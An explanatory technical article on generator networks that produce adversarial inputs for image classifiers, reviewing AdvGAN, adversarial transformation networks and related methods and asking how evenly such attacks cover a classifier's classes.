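# Generating adversarial inputs for every class of a classifier: generator networks and the problem of class coverage

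## What is an adversarial input, and what does a generator add?

An image classifier is a program that assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten handwritten digits or a thousand kinds of object. The accurate ones are neural networks, which can be fooled by pictures built so that people label them one way and the network labels them another. Such a picture is an *adversarial input*, and the network under attack is the *victim classifier*. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) give the example of a lion photograph that a network labels a library after changes too small for anyone to see.

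Researchers at first computed adversarial inputs one at a time. Later they also trained a second neural network, a *generator*, to produce them in large numbers. But a generator's inputs often lead the classifier to the same few wrong classes. A classifier with ten classes can mislabel each picture in nine ways, and a generator that isn't trained to cover them all may cause only two or three. A tester who relies on it then learns a lot about those classes and almost nothing about the rest.

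### Scores, probabilities and the predicted class

The last layer of a classifier with K classes outputs K numbers, the *logits*, one for each class. The *softmax* function converts the logits z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The *predicted class* is the one with the largest p, and it always has the largest logit too. Here is an invented example with three classes and a photograph of a cat, before and after an attack.

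| | Cat | Dog | Bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logits, original photograph | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Softmax output | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Logits, altered photograph | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Softmax output | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

The cat logit fell by 0.6, the dog logit rose by 0.7, and the prediction flipped to "dog". Dog had started only one point behind cat, while bird had started two points behind. Other things being equal, "bird" is therefore harder to reach, and an attacker who will accept any wrong answer gets "dog". The same effect over thousands of pictures is one reason to expect attacks to cluster in certain classes.

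### What counts as adversarial

Under the oldest definition, an attacker makes an adversarial input by adding a *perturbation* to a real picture, and a *perturbation budget* caps the size of that change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual measures of size: the number of altered pixels (L₀), the Euclidean length of the change (L₂) and the largest change to any one pixel (L∞). Work on generators most often uses an L∞ budget. For instance, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, which holds small colour photographs in ten classes, they allowed a change of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255.

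A budget that keeps the change too small to see also keeps the original label correct. An altered photo of a lion still shows a lion, so nobody has to check the label.

An *unrestricted adversarial input* is any picture that a classifier labels differently from people, whether or not it resembles an existing picture. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) writes this condition as o(x) ≠ f(x), where o(x) is the label that people would give to picture x and f(x) is the classifier's label. In the paper's example, an attacker with a perturbation budget can put stickers on a real stop sign, but an attacker without one can make a new sign in another font and size, as long as drivers still read it as a stop sign. Song and colleagues have realistic pictures in mind, but *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn,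 Pouget and colleagues, 2019) also accepts an ugly, obviously artificial 7 if people can see that it is a 7 and the classifier labels it as something else.

A generated picture's *intended class* is the class it is meant to show, and its *validity* is whether people see that class in it. Without a perturbation budget to guarantee validity, someone has to check it. Song and colleagues showed each image to five paid workers and took the majority answer.

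The choice of definition greatly affects the results. A digit classifier had been proven to fail on at most 5.8% of images under perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. Song and colleagues generated entirely new images of digits that this classifier got wrong, and people saw the intended digit in 88.8% of them. The team points out that the proof still holds, because it covers only small perturbations of existing images.

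*Fooling inputs* are unrecognisable to people and have no intended class, yet the classifier labels them with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues made them with an evolutionary algorithm that randomly mutates images and keeps the highest-scoring one so far for each class. Against an MNIST classifier, the algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to find images that scored at least 99.99% for each of the ten digits. ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder. After 20,000 generations of mutating individual pixels, the search had passed 99% confidence for 45 classes. A second version, which evolved regular patterns instead of individual pixels, reached high confidence in most classes.

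### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An *untargeted attack* succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a *targeted attack* succeeds only if the classifier predicts one particular wrong class, the *target class*. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal, so targeted and untargeted rates are not directly comparable.

Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the closest result. This makes it a poor tool for reaching all classes, because it discards the distant ones by design. For targeted attacks, they report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. On ImageNet, they sampled 100 of the 1,000 classes instead of trying every target, to save computation.

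Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the victim classifier. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the victim's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which describe how each logit would respond to a small change in each pixel. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Black-box attackers usually rely on a *surrogate*, a classifier they can inspect, often one trained to imitate the victim. They build inputs against the surrogate and hope for *transfer*, meaning that the same inputs also work on the victim.

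Adversarial inputs made for one network sometimes fool another. Some of the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved against one network also scored 99.99% on a second, while others worked only on the first. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on attacks to make it more resistant. The classifier kept 46% accuracy against the paper's strongest white-box attack and 64% against transferred attacks.

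### Attacking one input at a time

The standard per-input attack is *projected gradient descent*. Mądry and colleagues write L for the loss, the number that measures how badly the classifier does on picture x with true label y. The attack changes the picture so as to raise it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

At each step of an untargeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the true class with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies Π, which clips any pixel that has left the budget. With a budget of 8 and an α of 2, a pixel that starts at brightness 120 and moves up at every step goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, where the clip holds it. To aim at a target class, the attacker instead moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the loss for that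 class.

Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and the group conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the procedure as the standard benchmark for testing defences.

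Its weakness is that it starts over for every picture and every wrong class. Taking forty steps on each of 1,000 pictures towards each of nine wrong classes requires 360,000 gradient computations, and the next 1,000 pictures require another 360,000.

### Training once, attacking many times

A generator moves most of the attacker's computation into training, which adjusts the generator's parameters over many examples until its outputs fool the victim. Each attack then takes one *forward pass*, a single run of the network from input to output. Xiao and colleagues timed 1,000 attacks by their generator, AdvGAN, at under 0.01 seconds. A method that takes a single gradient step needed 0.06 seconds, and an optimisation attack that searches carefully for each perturbation needed more than three hours. These times exclude training the generator, and the gap between AdvGAN and the single-step method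 is modest. A generator saves a lot of time for someone who needs a great many strong attacks, for example to retrain a classifier on them.

Once trained, the generator also needs no further access to the victim model, a setting that Xiao and colleagues call *semi-whitebox*. If the victim is a black box, the attacker can train the generator on a surrogate model. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) gives the same reason for using generators, that they produce adversarial inputs directly instead of optimising each one repeatedly, but adds that AdvGAN has trouble producing perturbations that both look natural and transfer well to other models.

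However, a trained generator is specific to one victim classifier and, in the simplest designs, to one target class. *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018) reports that its method needs a new round of training for each target and again whenever the defender changes the model, though a few passes over the data are enough if the attacker starts from an existing generator. Dunn and colleagues trained eleven generators for ten digits, one for each target class and one for untargeted attacks. The same approach would require about a thousand generators for ImageNet's thousand classes.

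So a generator changes the coverage problem as well as the amount of computation needed. Someone running gradient steps can loop over the target classes and see which ones fail. A generator uses the same parameters for every output, and if training has pulled those parameters towards a few wrong classes that are easy to reach, drawing more samples will mostly give more inputs that the classifier assigns to those same classes.

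### The GAN game

Many attack generators descend from the *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). In a plain GAN, "adversarial" refers to a contest between two networks during training, not to an attack on a classifier.

The generator G takes a vector of random noise z and outputs a picture G(z). The *discriminator* D takes a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the training set and not from G. Training pulls one quantity in opposite directions:

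$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here p_data is the distribution of training pictures, p_z is the distribution of the noise, and 𝔼 stands for an average. Updates to D raise the quantity by making D better at telling real pictures from generated ones, while updates to G lower it by making the generated pictures harder to tell from real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated between one update to D and one to G. Early in training, the fakes are so easy for D to identify that the gradient for G is almost zero, so in practice they trained G to maximise log D(G(z)), which has the same end point and gives a stronger gradient.

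They also proved what the ideal end point is. Write p_g for the distribution of the generator's pictures. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

A picture three times as common in the training data as in the generator's output therefore scores 0.75. Substituting D* into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the generator does best when it reproduces its training distribution exactly, and D then outputs ½ for everything. The proof assumes that the networks can represent any function and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, neither of which is true in real training.

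If the training data is a collection of successful attacks (a *seed set*) and some class is missing from it, even a perfect GAN will leave that class out. The theorem also applies only to the plain GAN game. Once an attacker adds a term that rewards wrong predictions, the training distribution is generally no longer the optimum, and the theorem can't be used to predict how the wrong predictions will be spread over the classes.

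In practice, GANs often suffer from *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample it should. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this as "the Helvetica scenario", in which too many updates to G without updates to D lead G to map many different noise vectors to the same picture. A discriminator that receives one picture at a time cannot penalise this, since each copy may look real. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes one remedy from the GAN literature, which is to give the discriminator a measure of how similar the pictures in a batch are. But varied pictures do not guarantee varied errors by the victim, because a generator can produce many different 3s, 5s and 9s that the victim labels 8.

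A *conditional generator* takes a class as an extra input. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Mirza and Osindero fed the label to both the generator and the discriminator, so that the discriminator judges whether a picture is real given its label. In a later variant, the auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), the discriminator also predicts the class. Conditioning makes a generator respond to each label, but it does not ensure variety within one. Shirvani reproduces a set of typewriters from a conditional GAN that all look alike. The label in these designs is the intended class, meaning what the picture should show. In an attack, controlling that label does not by itself control which wrong class the victim predicts.

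*Diffusion models* have since overtaken GANs in image quality, and Shirvani describes them as the foundation of many text-to-image systems. Training adds noise to real pictures and teaches a network to remove it. The network can then generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it over a series of steps, often guided by a class label or a text description. An attacker can use the victim classifier's gradients to steer those steps. Diffusion models are slower than GANs because they usually need many forward passes per picture instead of one, though newer variants need fewer.

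### What "covering all classes" can mean

An adversarial input with an intended class involves two classes, the one people see and the one the victim predicts. The possible pairs form a grid with a row for each intended class and a column for each predicted class. The diagonal holds the correct predictions, and every other cell is a distinct kind of error. "All classes" could refer to the rows, the columns or the cells.

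| Meaning | What it requires | To fill, K = 10 | To fill, K = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended-class coverage | Attacks succeed on pictures of every class | 10 | 1,000 |
| Output-class coverage | Every class turns up as a wrong prediction | 10 | 1,000 |
| Pairwise coverage | Every ordered pair of intended and predicted class turns up | 90 | 999,000 |

A generator can attack every intended class without reaching every output class, and it can do both without covering every pair of intended and output classes. If the classifier labels a generator's 8s as 3 and all its other digits as 8, the generator has attacked all ten intended classes but reached only two output classes and 10 of the 90 pairs. Carlini and Wagner illustrate their attacks with a rule that changes each digit to the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. A generator that followed this rule would cover all ten intended classes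 and all ten output classes, but still only 10 of the 90 pairs.

Full pairwise coverage implies the other two kinds of coverage, but it is hard to achieve. Dunn and colleagues looked for unrestricted attacks for every pair of true class and target label in MNIST, with up to 100 seconds of generation for each, and found none for pictures of a 0 that the classifier would label 1. Fooling inputs have no true class, so only coverage of the target labels applies to them.

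*Class coverage* on its own means output-class coverage, which is how many of the K classes the successful attacks reach as predictions and how evenly the attacks are spread across them. An untargeted success rate does not measure this, since the generator that turns nearly everything into an 8 scores 100%.

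## How does a network learn to turn real inputs into attacks?

The earliest attack generators edit real pictures. During training, the generator alters a picture, the victim classifier labels the result, and a loss function measures how far the victim's output is from the attacker's goal. Training backpropagates this loss through the victim to the generator but updates only the generator's parameters. The main designs differ mostly in their losses, and the loss also affects which wrong classes the generator learns to make the victim predict.

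### Moving one class to the top

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g to rewrite a picture x so that the victim f would predict a chosen class t. Training minimises this sum over the training pictures:

$$\sum_i \; \beta\, L_X\big(g(x_i),\, x_i\big) + L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, f(x_i)\big)$$

L_X is the Euclidean distance between the new picture and the old one, and the weight β sets how much that distance matters. L_Y is the distance between the victim's probabilities for the new picture and a *reranked* copy of its probabilities for the old one. To build this copy, the attacker replaces the probability of class t with α times the largest probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Baluja and Fischer set α to 1.5.

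In the earlier cat example, the victim gave 0.67 to cat, 0.24 to dog and 0.09 to bird. If the target is bird, 1.5 × 0.67 ≈ 1.0 replaces the 0.09, and rescaling gives 0.52 for bird, 0.35 for cat and 0.13 for dog. Bird now leads, but cat still ranks above dog. Keeping the other classes in order lets the network leave most of the picture unchanged, whereas a simpler loss with a target of 1 for bird and 0 for everything else would force it to remove every trace of the cat. The attacker also needs no labels, because the training target is computed from the victim's own outputs.

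The target class t affects this procedure only through the reranking. The network does not take t as an input, so it always changes a given picture in the same way, and each target requires its own network. Baluja and Fischer trained ten networks, one for each MNIST digit.

For one of the three architectures they tried, the average success rate over the ten networks was 66.6% at β = 0.010, 82.5% at 0.005 and 91.4% at 0.001. The digits resembled the originals less as β fell. At the highest β, they found no 0 that the victim labelled 1. Dunn and colleagues' generators also failed on this pair.

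Few images may reach every class even when the average success rate across targets is high. Baluja and Fischer passed 1,000 test digits through all ten networks of this architecture at β = 0.005, and only 283 reached all ten classes. If each of the nine wrong targets had succeeded independently 82.5% of the time, about 177 images would be expected to reach all ten. The failures are therefore concentrated on certain images, but most images still miss at least one class. When Baluja and Fischer instead chained the networks, feeding each one the previous one's output, 741 images succeeded at every step, but most were no longer recognisable by the ninth.

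On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attempted four of the 1,000 possible targets: binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra. Three of their designs redrew the whole picture and reached the target in 56.6% to 92.1% of cases. Two others produced only a perturbation to add to the picture. They succeeded in 43.2% to 85.6% of cases for three of the targets, but in only 0.2% and 0.0% for volcano, which is odd because the training settings had been tuned on volcano alone. The design that scored 0.0% on volcano still averages 61% over the four targets, so the average alone would not show that it failed completely on one of them.

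The attacks also worked much less often on classifiers other than the victim. One MNIST network reached its target 82.5% of the time on its own victim, but only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time on four other digit classifiers. The rate was 15.7% on one of the four that had the same architecture as the victim and differed only in its random starting weights.

### AdvGAN's three losses

Xiao and colleagues added a discriminator, D. Their generator G takes a real picture x and outputs a perturbation G(x), which the attacker adds to the picture. The victim network f classifies the sum x + G(x), and D estimates the probability that it is an unaltered picture. D compares it with real pictures of the original class, so an altered picture of a cat has to look like a real picture of a cat.

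Each part of the system has its own loss:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \ell_f\big(x + G(x),\, t\big)$$

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big)$$

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\, \lVert G(x) \rVert_2 - c\big)$$

L_adv is small when the victim predicts the target class t. L_GAN is the GAN game from the first section, with x + G(x) in place of a picture made from noise. L_hinge is zero while the Euclidean length of the perturbation stays below a limit c, and grows with the excess above it. The full objective adds them up:

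$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}$$

The generator's updates lower L, and the discriminator's raise it. A larger α favours pictures that pass as real, and a larger β favours small perturbations. (These α and β are unrelated to Baluja and Fischer's.) L_adv has no weight, so lowering both α and β makes the attack matter more.

The hinge term is only a penalty on the perturbation's total length, so it can't guarantee a limit on how much any single pixel changes. Xiao and colleagues applied their per-pixel budgets separately.

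The experiments used a squared-error version of the GAN loss instead of the logarithmic one because it trains more stably. For ℓ_f, they used a loss from Carlini and Wagner, which is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, or zero once the target's logit is the largest.

### One training step in numbers

Suppose a cat picture has only two pixels, with brightness 0.6 and 0.2. The victim's cat logit is four times the first pixel, and its dog logit is four times the second. The target is dog. The generator has one parameter, s, which it subtracts from the first pixel and adds to the second. The discriminator computes a = 2 × (first pixel − second pixel) and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−a). Let c be 0.1 and both weights be 1.

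At s = 0.1, the altered picture is (0.5, 0.3) and the logits are 2.0 for cat and 1.2 for dog, so the attack fails by 0.8. The discriminator outputs 0.60, so the generator's part of L_GAN is log(1 − 0.60) = −0.91. The perturbation has length 0.14, which exceeds c by 0.04.

| Term | Value at s = 0.1 | Slope as s grows | Value at s = 0.205 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L_adv | 0.80 | −8.0 | 0 |
| L_GAN (generator's part) | −0.91 | +2.4 | −0.68 |
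| L_hinge | 0.04 | +1.4 | 0.19 |
| Total | −0.07 | −4.2 | −0.49 |

A larger s helps the attack but makes the picture less realistic and the perturbation longer. The attack term has the steepest slope, so the total loss falls as s grows. With a learning rate of 0.025, s increases by 0.025 × 4.2 = 0.105. The picture becomes (0.395, 0.405), the logits become 1.58 for cat and 1.62 for dog, and the victim now predicts dog. The discriminator then takes its own step, raising its output for the real picture and lowering it for the altered one.

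The weights can change whether the attack succeeds. With α = 4, the slopes would add up to −8.0 + 9.6 + 1.4 = +3.0, so the same step would shrink s to 0.025 and the victim would still predict cat. Even with α = 1, L_adv is flat once dog leads, and the other two terms start to reduce s again. The generator's outputs therefore tend to stay just past the boundary between the two classes.

A real generator has many parameters, and the same set must work for every picture. Training averages these slopes over a batch of pictures, with 128 per batch in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

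### What AdvGAN achieved

These results date from 2017 and 2018, and most come from small images. On MNIST, the full loss gave a targeted success rate of 98.3%. Removing the discriminator lowered the rate to 91.1%, and also replacing the hinge with a plain penalty on length lowered it to 86.2%. The benefit of the realism term is surprising, since in the toy example it works against the attack. Xiao and colleagues suggest that attacks closer to real pictures may work better, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

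When the victim is a black box, the attacker trains a surrogate to copy its outputs, a process called *distillation*. In the static version, the attacker trains the surrogate on ordinary pictures, then trains the generator against it. In the dynamic version, after each update to the generator, the attacker sends the new adversarial inputs to the victim and trains the surrogate on the victim's outputs.

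| Victim | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The static version did best on model C, probably because the surrogate had model C's architecture. The dynamic version did well on every model, but the attacker has to query the victim throughout training.

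Defences sharply cut the success rates. Xiao and colleagues trained generators against ordinary classifiers, then tested the attacks on versions trained on adversarial inputs. AdvGAN succeeded 5.6% to 18.7% of the time on MNIST and 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10. It still beat both rival attacks in 14 of 15 comparisons.

The best-known number in the paper, 92.76%, is the accuracy that a classifier kept under AdvGAN's attack, not the attack's success rate. It comes from a public contest, *mnist challenge*, in which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited attacks on a digit classifier that they had trained to resist them and whose weights they kept secret. Entrants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 MNIST test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The organisers counted any wrong label as an error and ranked the entries by the classifier's remaining accuracy, lowest first. Under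 AdvGAN's attack, the classifier labelled 9,276 images correctly and got 724 wrong, including any that it would have missed without an attack. The runner-up left it at 93.54%, so AdvGAN won by 78 images.

Xiao and colleagues also attacked the contest's public network with full access to it, reducing its accuracy to 88.93%. Madry and colleagues kept a separate white-box leaderboard for the secret network, which the organisers later released. When they stopped taking submissions in May 2022, the best listed attack, from August 2021, had reduced that network's accuracy to 88.00%.

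Xiao and colleagues tested their attack on only 100 ImageNet pictures. They gave each picture a random wrong class as its target and changed no pixel by more than 0.01. All 100 attacks fooled the victim network, Inception-v3. Paid workers who saw each pair of original and altered pictures for two seconds picked the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. But with one target per picture, the test covered at most 100 of the 1,000 classes as targets.

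### A hard budget, and one pattern for every picture

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2018) replaced the hinge penalty with a hard limit on the size of the perturbation. The method multiplies the generator's raw output by min(1, ε/‖output‖), where ε is the budget. With a budget of 10 brightness steps, a raw perturbation whose largest change is 25 shrinks to 40% of its size, and one whose largest change is 6 stays as it is.

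The same setup can produce two kinds of attack. For an *image-dependent* perturbation, the generator receives a picture and outputs a change for that picture alone. For a *universal* perturbation, the generator receives a fixed pattern of random noise, and the attacker adds the resulting perturbation to every picture. The universal attack is harder because the same perturbation has to work on pictures of every kind.

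Their targeted loss is the logarithm of the cross-entropy between the victim's output and the target class, which is itself minus the logarithm of the target's probability. They trained generators for 10 randomly sampled ImageNet classes, with Inception-v3 as the victim and a budget of 10. On the 50,000 validation images, image-dependent attacks reached the target 89.1% of the time on average, and universal ones 52.0%. Three universal patterns shown in the paper reached their targets 74.1% (soccer ball), 63.6% (knot) and 61.8% (finch) of the time, and each contains shapes that resemble its target.

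Poursaeed and colleagues tried a discriminator but got worse results, and their final method doesn't use one. Xiao and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST. The two groups used different data, victim classifiers and ways of limiting the perturbation, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Still, a discriminator isn't essential to a strong attack within a perturbation budget, where the small size of the change already keeps the picture looking like the original.

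Poursaeed and colleagues' untargeted universal attacks contain an early hint of clustering. One generator, free to cause any error, converged on a pattern with a bird-like shape in one corner. They attribute this to a bird being the easiest way to fool the classifier on the most pictures. The attack changed up to 94.9% of predictions, depending on which classifier was attacked.

### Starting from the victim's own features

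A classifier turns a picture into a series of intermediate results, or *features*, before it computes its logits. In 2019, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues introduced *AdvGAN++*, which feeds the generator these features instead of the picture. It takes them from the victim's last convolutional layer, late in the processing, and adds random noise. The generator outputs a complete new picture, and a penalty on its distance from the original keeps it close. They argued that features should be a better starting point than pixels because earlier work had found them easier to disturb.

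Mangla and colleagues report higher success rates for AdvGAN++ than for AdvGAN on all three classifiers they attacked: 98.4% against 97.9% on MNIST, and 97.2% against 94.7% and 99.92% against 99.3% on CIFAR-10. The comparison is weaker than these figures suggest, because AdvGAN++ is trained to cause any wrong answer, while the AdvGAN figures appear to come from Xiao and colleagues' paper, which concentrated on targeted attacks. Untargeted attacks are easier, which could account for gaps this small.

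The gaps on defended classifiers are larger, for example 32.34% against 14.32% for one CIFAR-10 network. But two rows of that comparison seem to be swapped. Xiao and colleagues list 14.32% for a different defence and 29.47% for the one in question. With their labels, the gap is about 3 points instead of 18.

Baluja and Fischer had already tried something similar by giving their MNIST networks the victim's internal activations in addition to the picture. Success rates changed by a few points in either direction, but a larger share of the successful attacks kept the true class in second place. An attacker who uses the victim's features must also run part of the victim for every new picture, which gives up AdvGAN's advantage of needing no access after training.

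### How the designs have aged

Later work has mostly pursued attacks that transfer to other classifiers. *PAR-AdvGAN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) retrained AdvGAN against ImageNet classifiers and tested it on networks it had not trained against. When AdvGAN was trained against Inception-v3, its average untargeted success rate was between 31.0% and 63.8%, depending on perturbation size. The average never exceeded 27.7% when it was trained against ResNet-50.

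Their own version applies the generator several times. Each pass takes both the latest altered picture and the original as input, and extra penalties stop the changes from accumulating. This raised the ResNet-50 averages to between 48.2% and 63.8%. With a third surrogate and the largest perturbations, however, plain AdvGAN scored 73.7% and the new version 57.2%.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested seven generator attacks on eight ordinary classifiers and five defences, with changes limited to 16 brightness steps out of 255. The best attack, LTP, had an average success rate of 75.1%, compared with 52.2% for GE-AdvGAN, a later variant of AdvGAN. LTP trains its generator to push the surrogate's internal features as far as possible from those of the original picture, using a loss that doesn't involve classes. Wang and colleagues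 counted any misclassification as a success, so their ranking does not measure class coverage.

### What these losses leave open

An untargeted loss has the same value whichever wrong class the victim predicts. In AdvGAN++, the misclassification loss is the probability the victim gives the true class. Suppose the true class is cat and its probability has fallen to 0.05. The loss is then 0.05 whether the victim gives 0.90 to dog and 0.05 to bird or the reverse. Poursaeed and colleagues' untargeted loss is −log of the cross-entropy with the true class, which is −1.10 in both cases. Neither loss penalises a generator for sending every picture to the same class or rewards it for finding a new one.

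Poursaeed and colleagues also tried a loss that targets, for each picture, the class to which the victim assigns the lowest probability. It caused errors about as well as their first loss. Different pictures can have different targets, but this doesn't guarantee that the attacks cover many classes, because the same few classes could be the least likely for most pictures.

A fixed-target loss lets the attacker choose the target class and makes failures easy to see, as with Baluja and Fischer's volcano target, but it requires a separate generator for every class. Each of their ImageNet networks trained for 6,400 steps, and the smallest had 3.4 million parameters. Covering all 1,000 classes this way would take 6.4 million steps and at least 3.4 billion parameters. Later generators, such as AI-GAN, avoid this by taking the target class as an extra input.

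## How does a network learn to invent whole adversarial inputs?

AdvGAN and similar methods edit a real picture whose label the attacker already knows. A picture generated from random noise comes with no label, so the attacker can't tell from the victim classifier's prediction alone whether that prediction is wrong.

Attackers use a conditional generator g(z, y), which takes a noise vector z and an intended class y, to give each invented input a provisional label. If they request an 8, they treat the output as an 8 and count a success when the victim classifier predicts anything else. The count is reliable only if the generator draws the class it was given. Suppose an attacker requests a 3 and trains the generator to make the victim predict 8. The easiest way to get that prediction is to draw an 8. The victim would then be correct, but an automatic count would record a successful attack.

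False successes are common even when the generator hasn't been trained to attack. Dunn and colleagues generated digits with an ordinary conditional GAN, kept those that a victim labelled differently from the intended class, and asked people what they saw. People saw the intended digit in only 66% of them, so about a third of the victim's apparent mistakes may have been the generator's. Morris (2020) makes a similar point about attacks on language models in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*. A second model judges whether each of those attacks is valid, and an apparent success may be due to a flaw in that model rather than in the victim. For invented pictures, researchers usually pay people to judge.

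### Searching the noise of a fixed generator

In 2018, Song and colleagues trained a generator on ordinary pictures, left it unchanged, and searched for noise vectors that it turns into adversarial inputs. The generator was an AC-GAN, which includes an auxiliary classifier that predicts each picture's class. They trained one for each of three datasets: MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and CelebA (celebrity faces, which they divided into female and male).

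The attacker chooses an intended class y_s and a target class y_t, draws a random noise vector z⁰, and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f(y_t \mid x) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid x), \qquad x = g(z, y_s)$$

Here f(y | x) is the victim's probability for class y, c(y | x) is the auxiliary classifier's, and m is the number of entries in z. The first term falls as the victim assigns more probability to the target class. The λ₁ term is zero while every entry of z stays within ε of its starting value. The λ₂ term falls as the auxiliary classifier assigns more probability to the intended class, which helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes.

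The λ₁ term keeps the pictures varied, because without it many starting points might lead to the same picture. On MNIST, ε was 0.1 and λ₁ was 50 or 100. If every entry of z moves by 0.2, the average excess over ε is 0.1, which adds 10 to the loss when λ₁ is 100. Raising the target's probability from 1% to 99% lowers the first term by only 4.6, so the search has to stay close to its starting point. If the victim still doesn't predict the target after a fixed number of steps (500 for targeted attacks on MNIST), the attacker draws a new z⁰ and starts again.

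Song and colleagues set λ₂ to 100 for house numbers and faces, but to zero in every MNIST experiment. The auxiliary classifier therefore had no part in the MNIST searches, and those digits were valid only when the generator produced the class it was given.

Small changes to z can be enough because z has many entries. If the victim's score is roughly linear in z and the weights average 0.5 in size, moving 100 entries by 0.1 each in the most harmful direction shifts the score by 5. Song and colleagues offer this as an idealised explanation, modelled on the older argument that tiny changes to many pixels add up.

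For an untargeted attack, the first term becomes minus the logarithm of the largest wrong-class probability. The search then favours whichever wrong class already has the highest probability.

### What people saw

Five workers judged each image and could answer "N/A" if it showed none of the classes. On real MNIST digits, their majority vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time, so carelessness can't explain much of the disagreement on generated images.

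The attacker restarts the search until the victim classifier mislabels the image, so every image in the test had already fooled its victim. Song and colleagues' success rates are the share of these images in which people saw the intended class. The rates measure validity, not how many restarts an image needed.

For the untargeted attacks, the team made 1,000 images of each digit against each of two classifiers with proven resistance to small perturbations. The overall success rates were 86.6% and 88.8%, but for the digit 1 they were only 48.3% and 57.3%. The rate for the digit 7 was about 81% on both classifiers, and for every other digit it was at least 85.7%. A 1 is a single stroke, so perhaps almost any change that fools the classifier also makes the 1 look like something else.

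The targeted attacks were against classifiers trained on adversarial inputs, with 100 images for each pair of intended and target classes. A variant of the method also adds a small trainable perturbation, up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, to the finished image.

| Dataset | Noise search alone | With added perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 91.1% | 86.7% |

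People could often tell that the images were artificial. Shown a real digit beside a generated one, workers picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time for one of the proven classifiers and 78.2% for the other, while guessing would give 50%. When Song and colleagues instead used projected gradient descent, with budgets large enough for a similar success rate, workers spotted the perturbed images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. A conference reviewer of the paper was unimpressed by this comparison, saying that the generated digits also looked distorted and the perturbed ones looked like ordinary digits on a fuzzy background. In a larger study, *SCOOTER* (2025), people also noticed images from three newer attacks based on diffusion models.

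To measure transfer, Song and colleagues took the MNIST images that people had confirmed, all built to fool one network, and tested them on five other classifiers. These classifiers labelled 77.1% to 95.1% of the images correctly without the added perturbation, and 63.0% to 84.9% with it. The largest drop, from 98.2% on ordinary digits to 63.0%, was on one of the proven classifiers. On four of the five, more than half of the drop appeared only with the added perturbation, so the invented shapes themselves transferred rather weakly.

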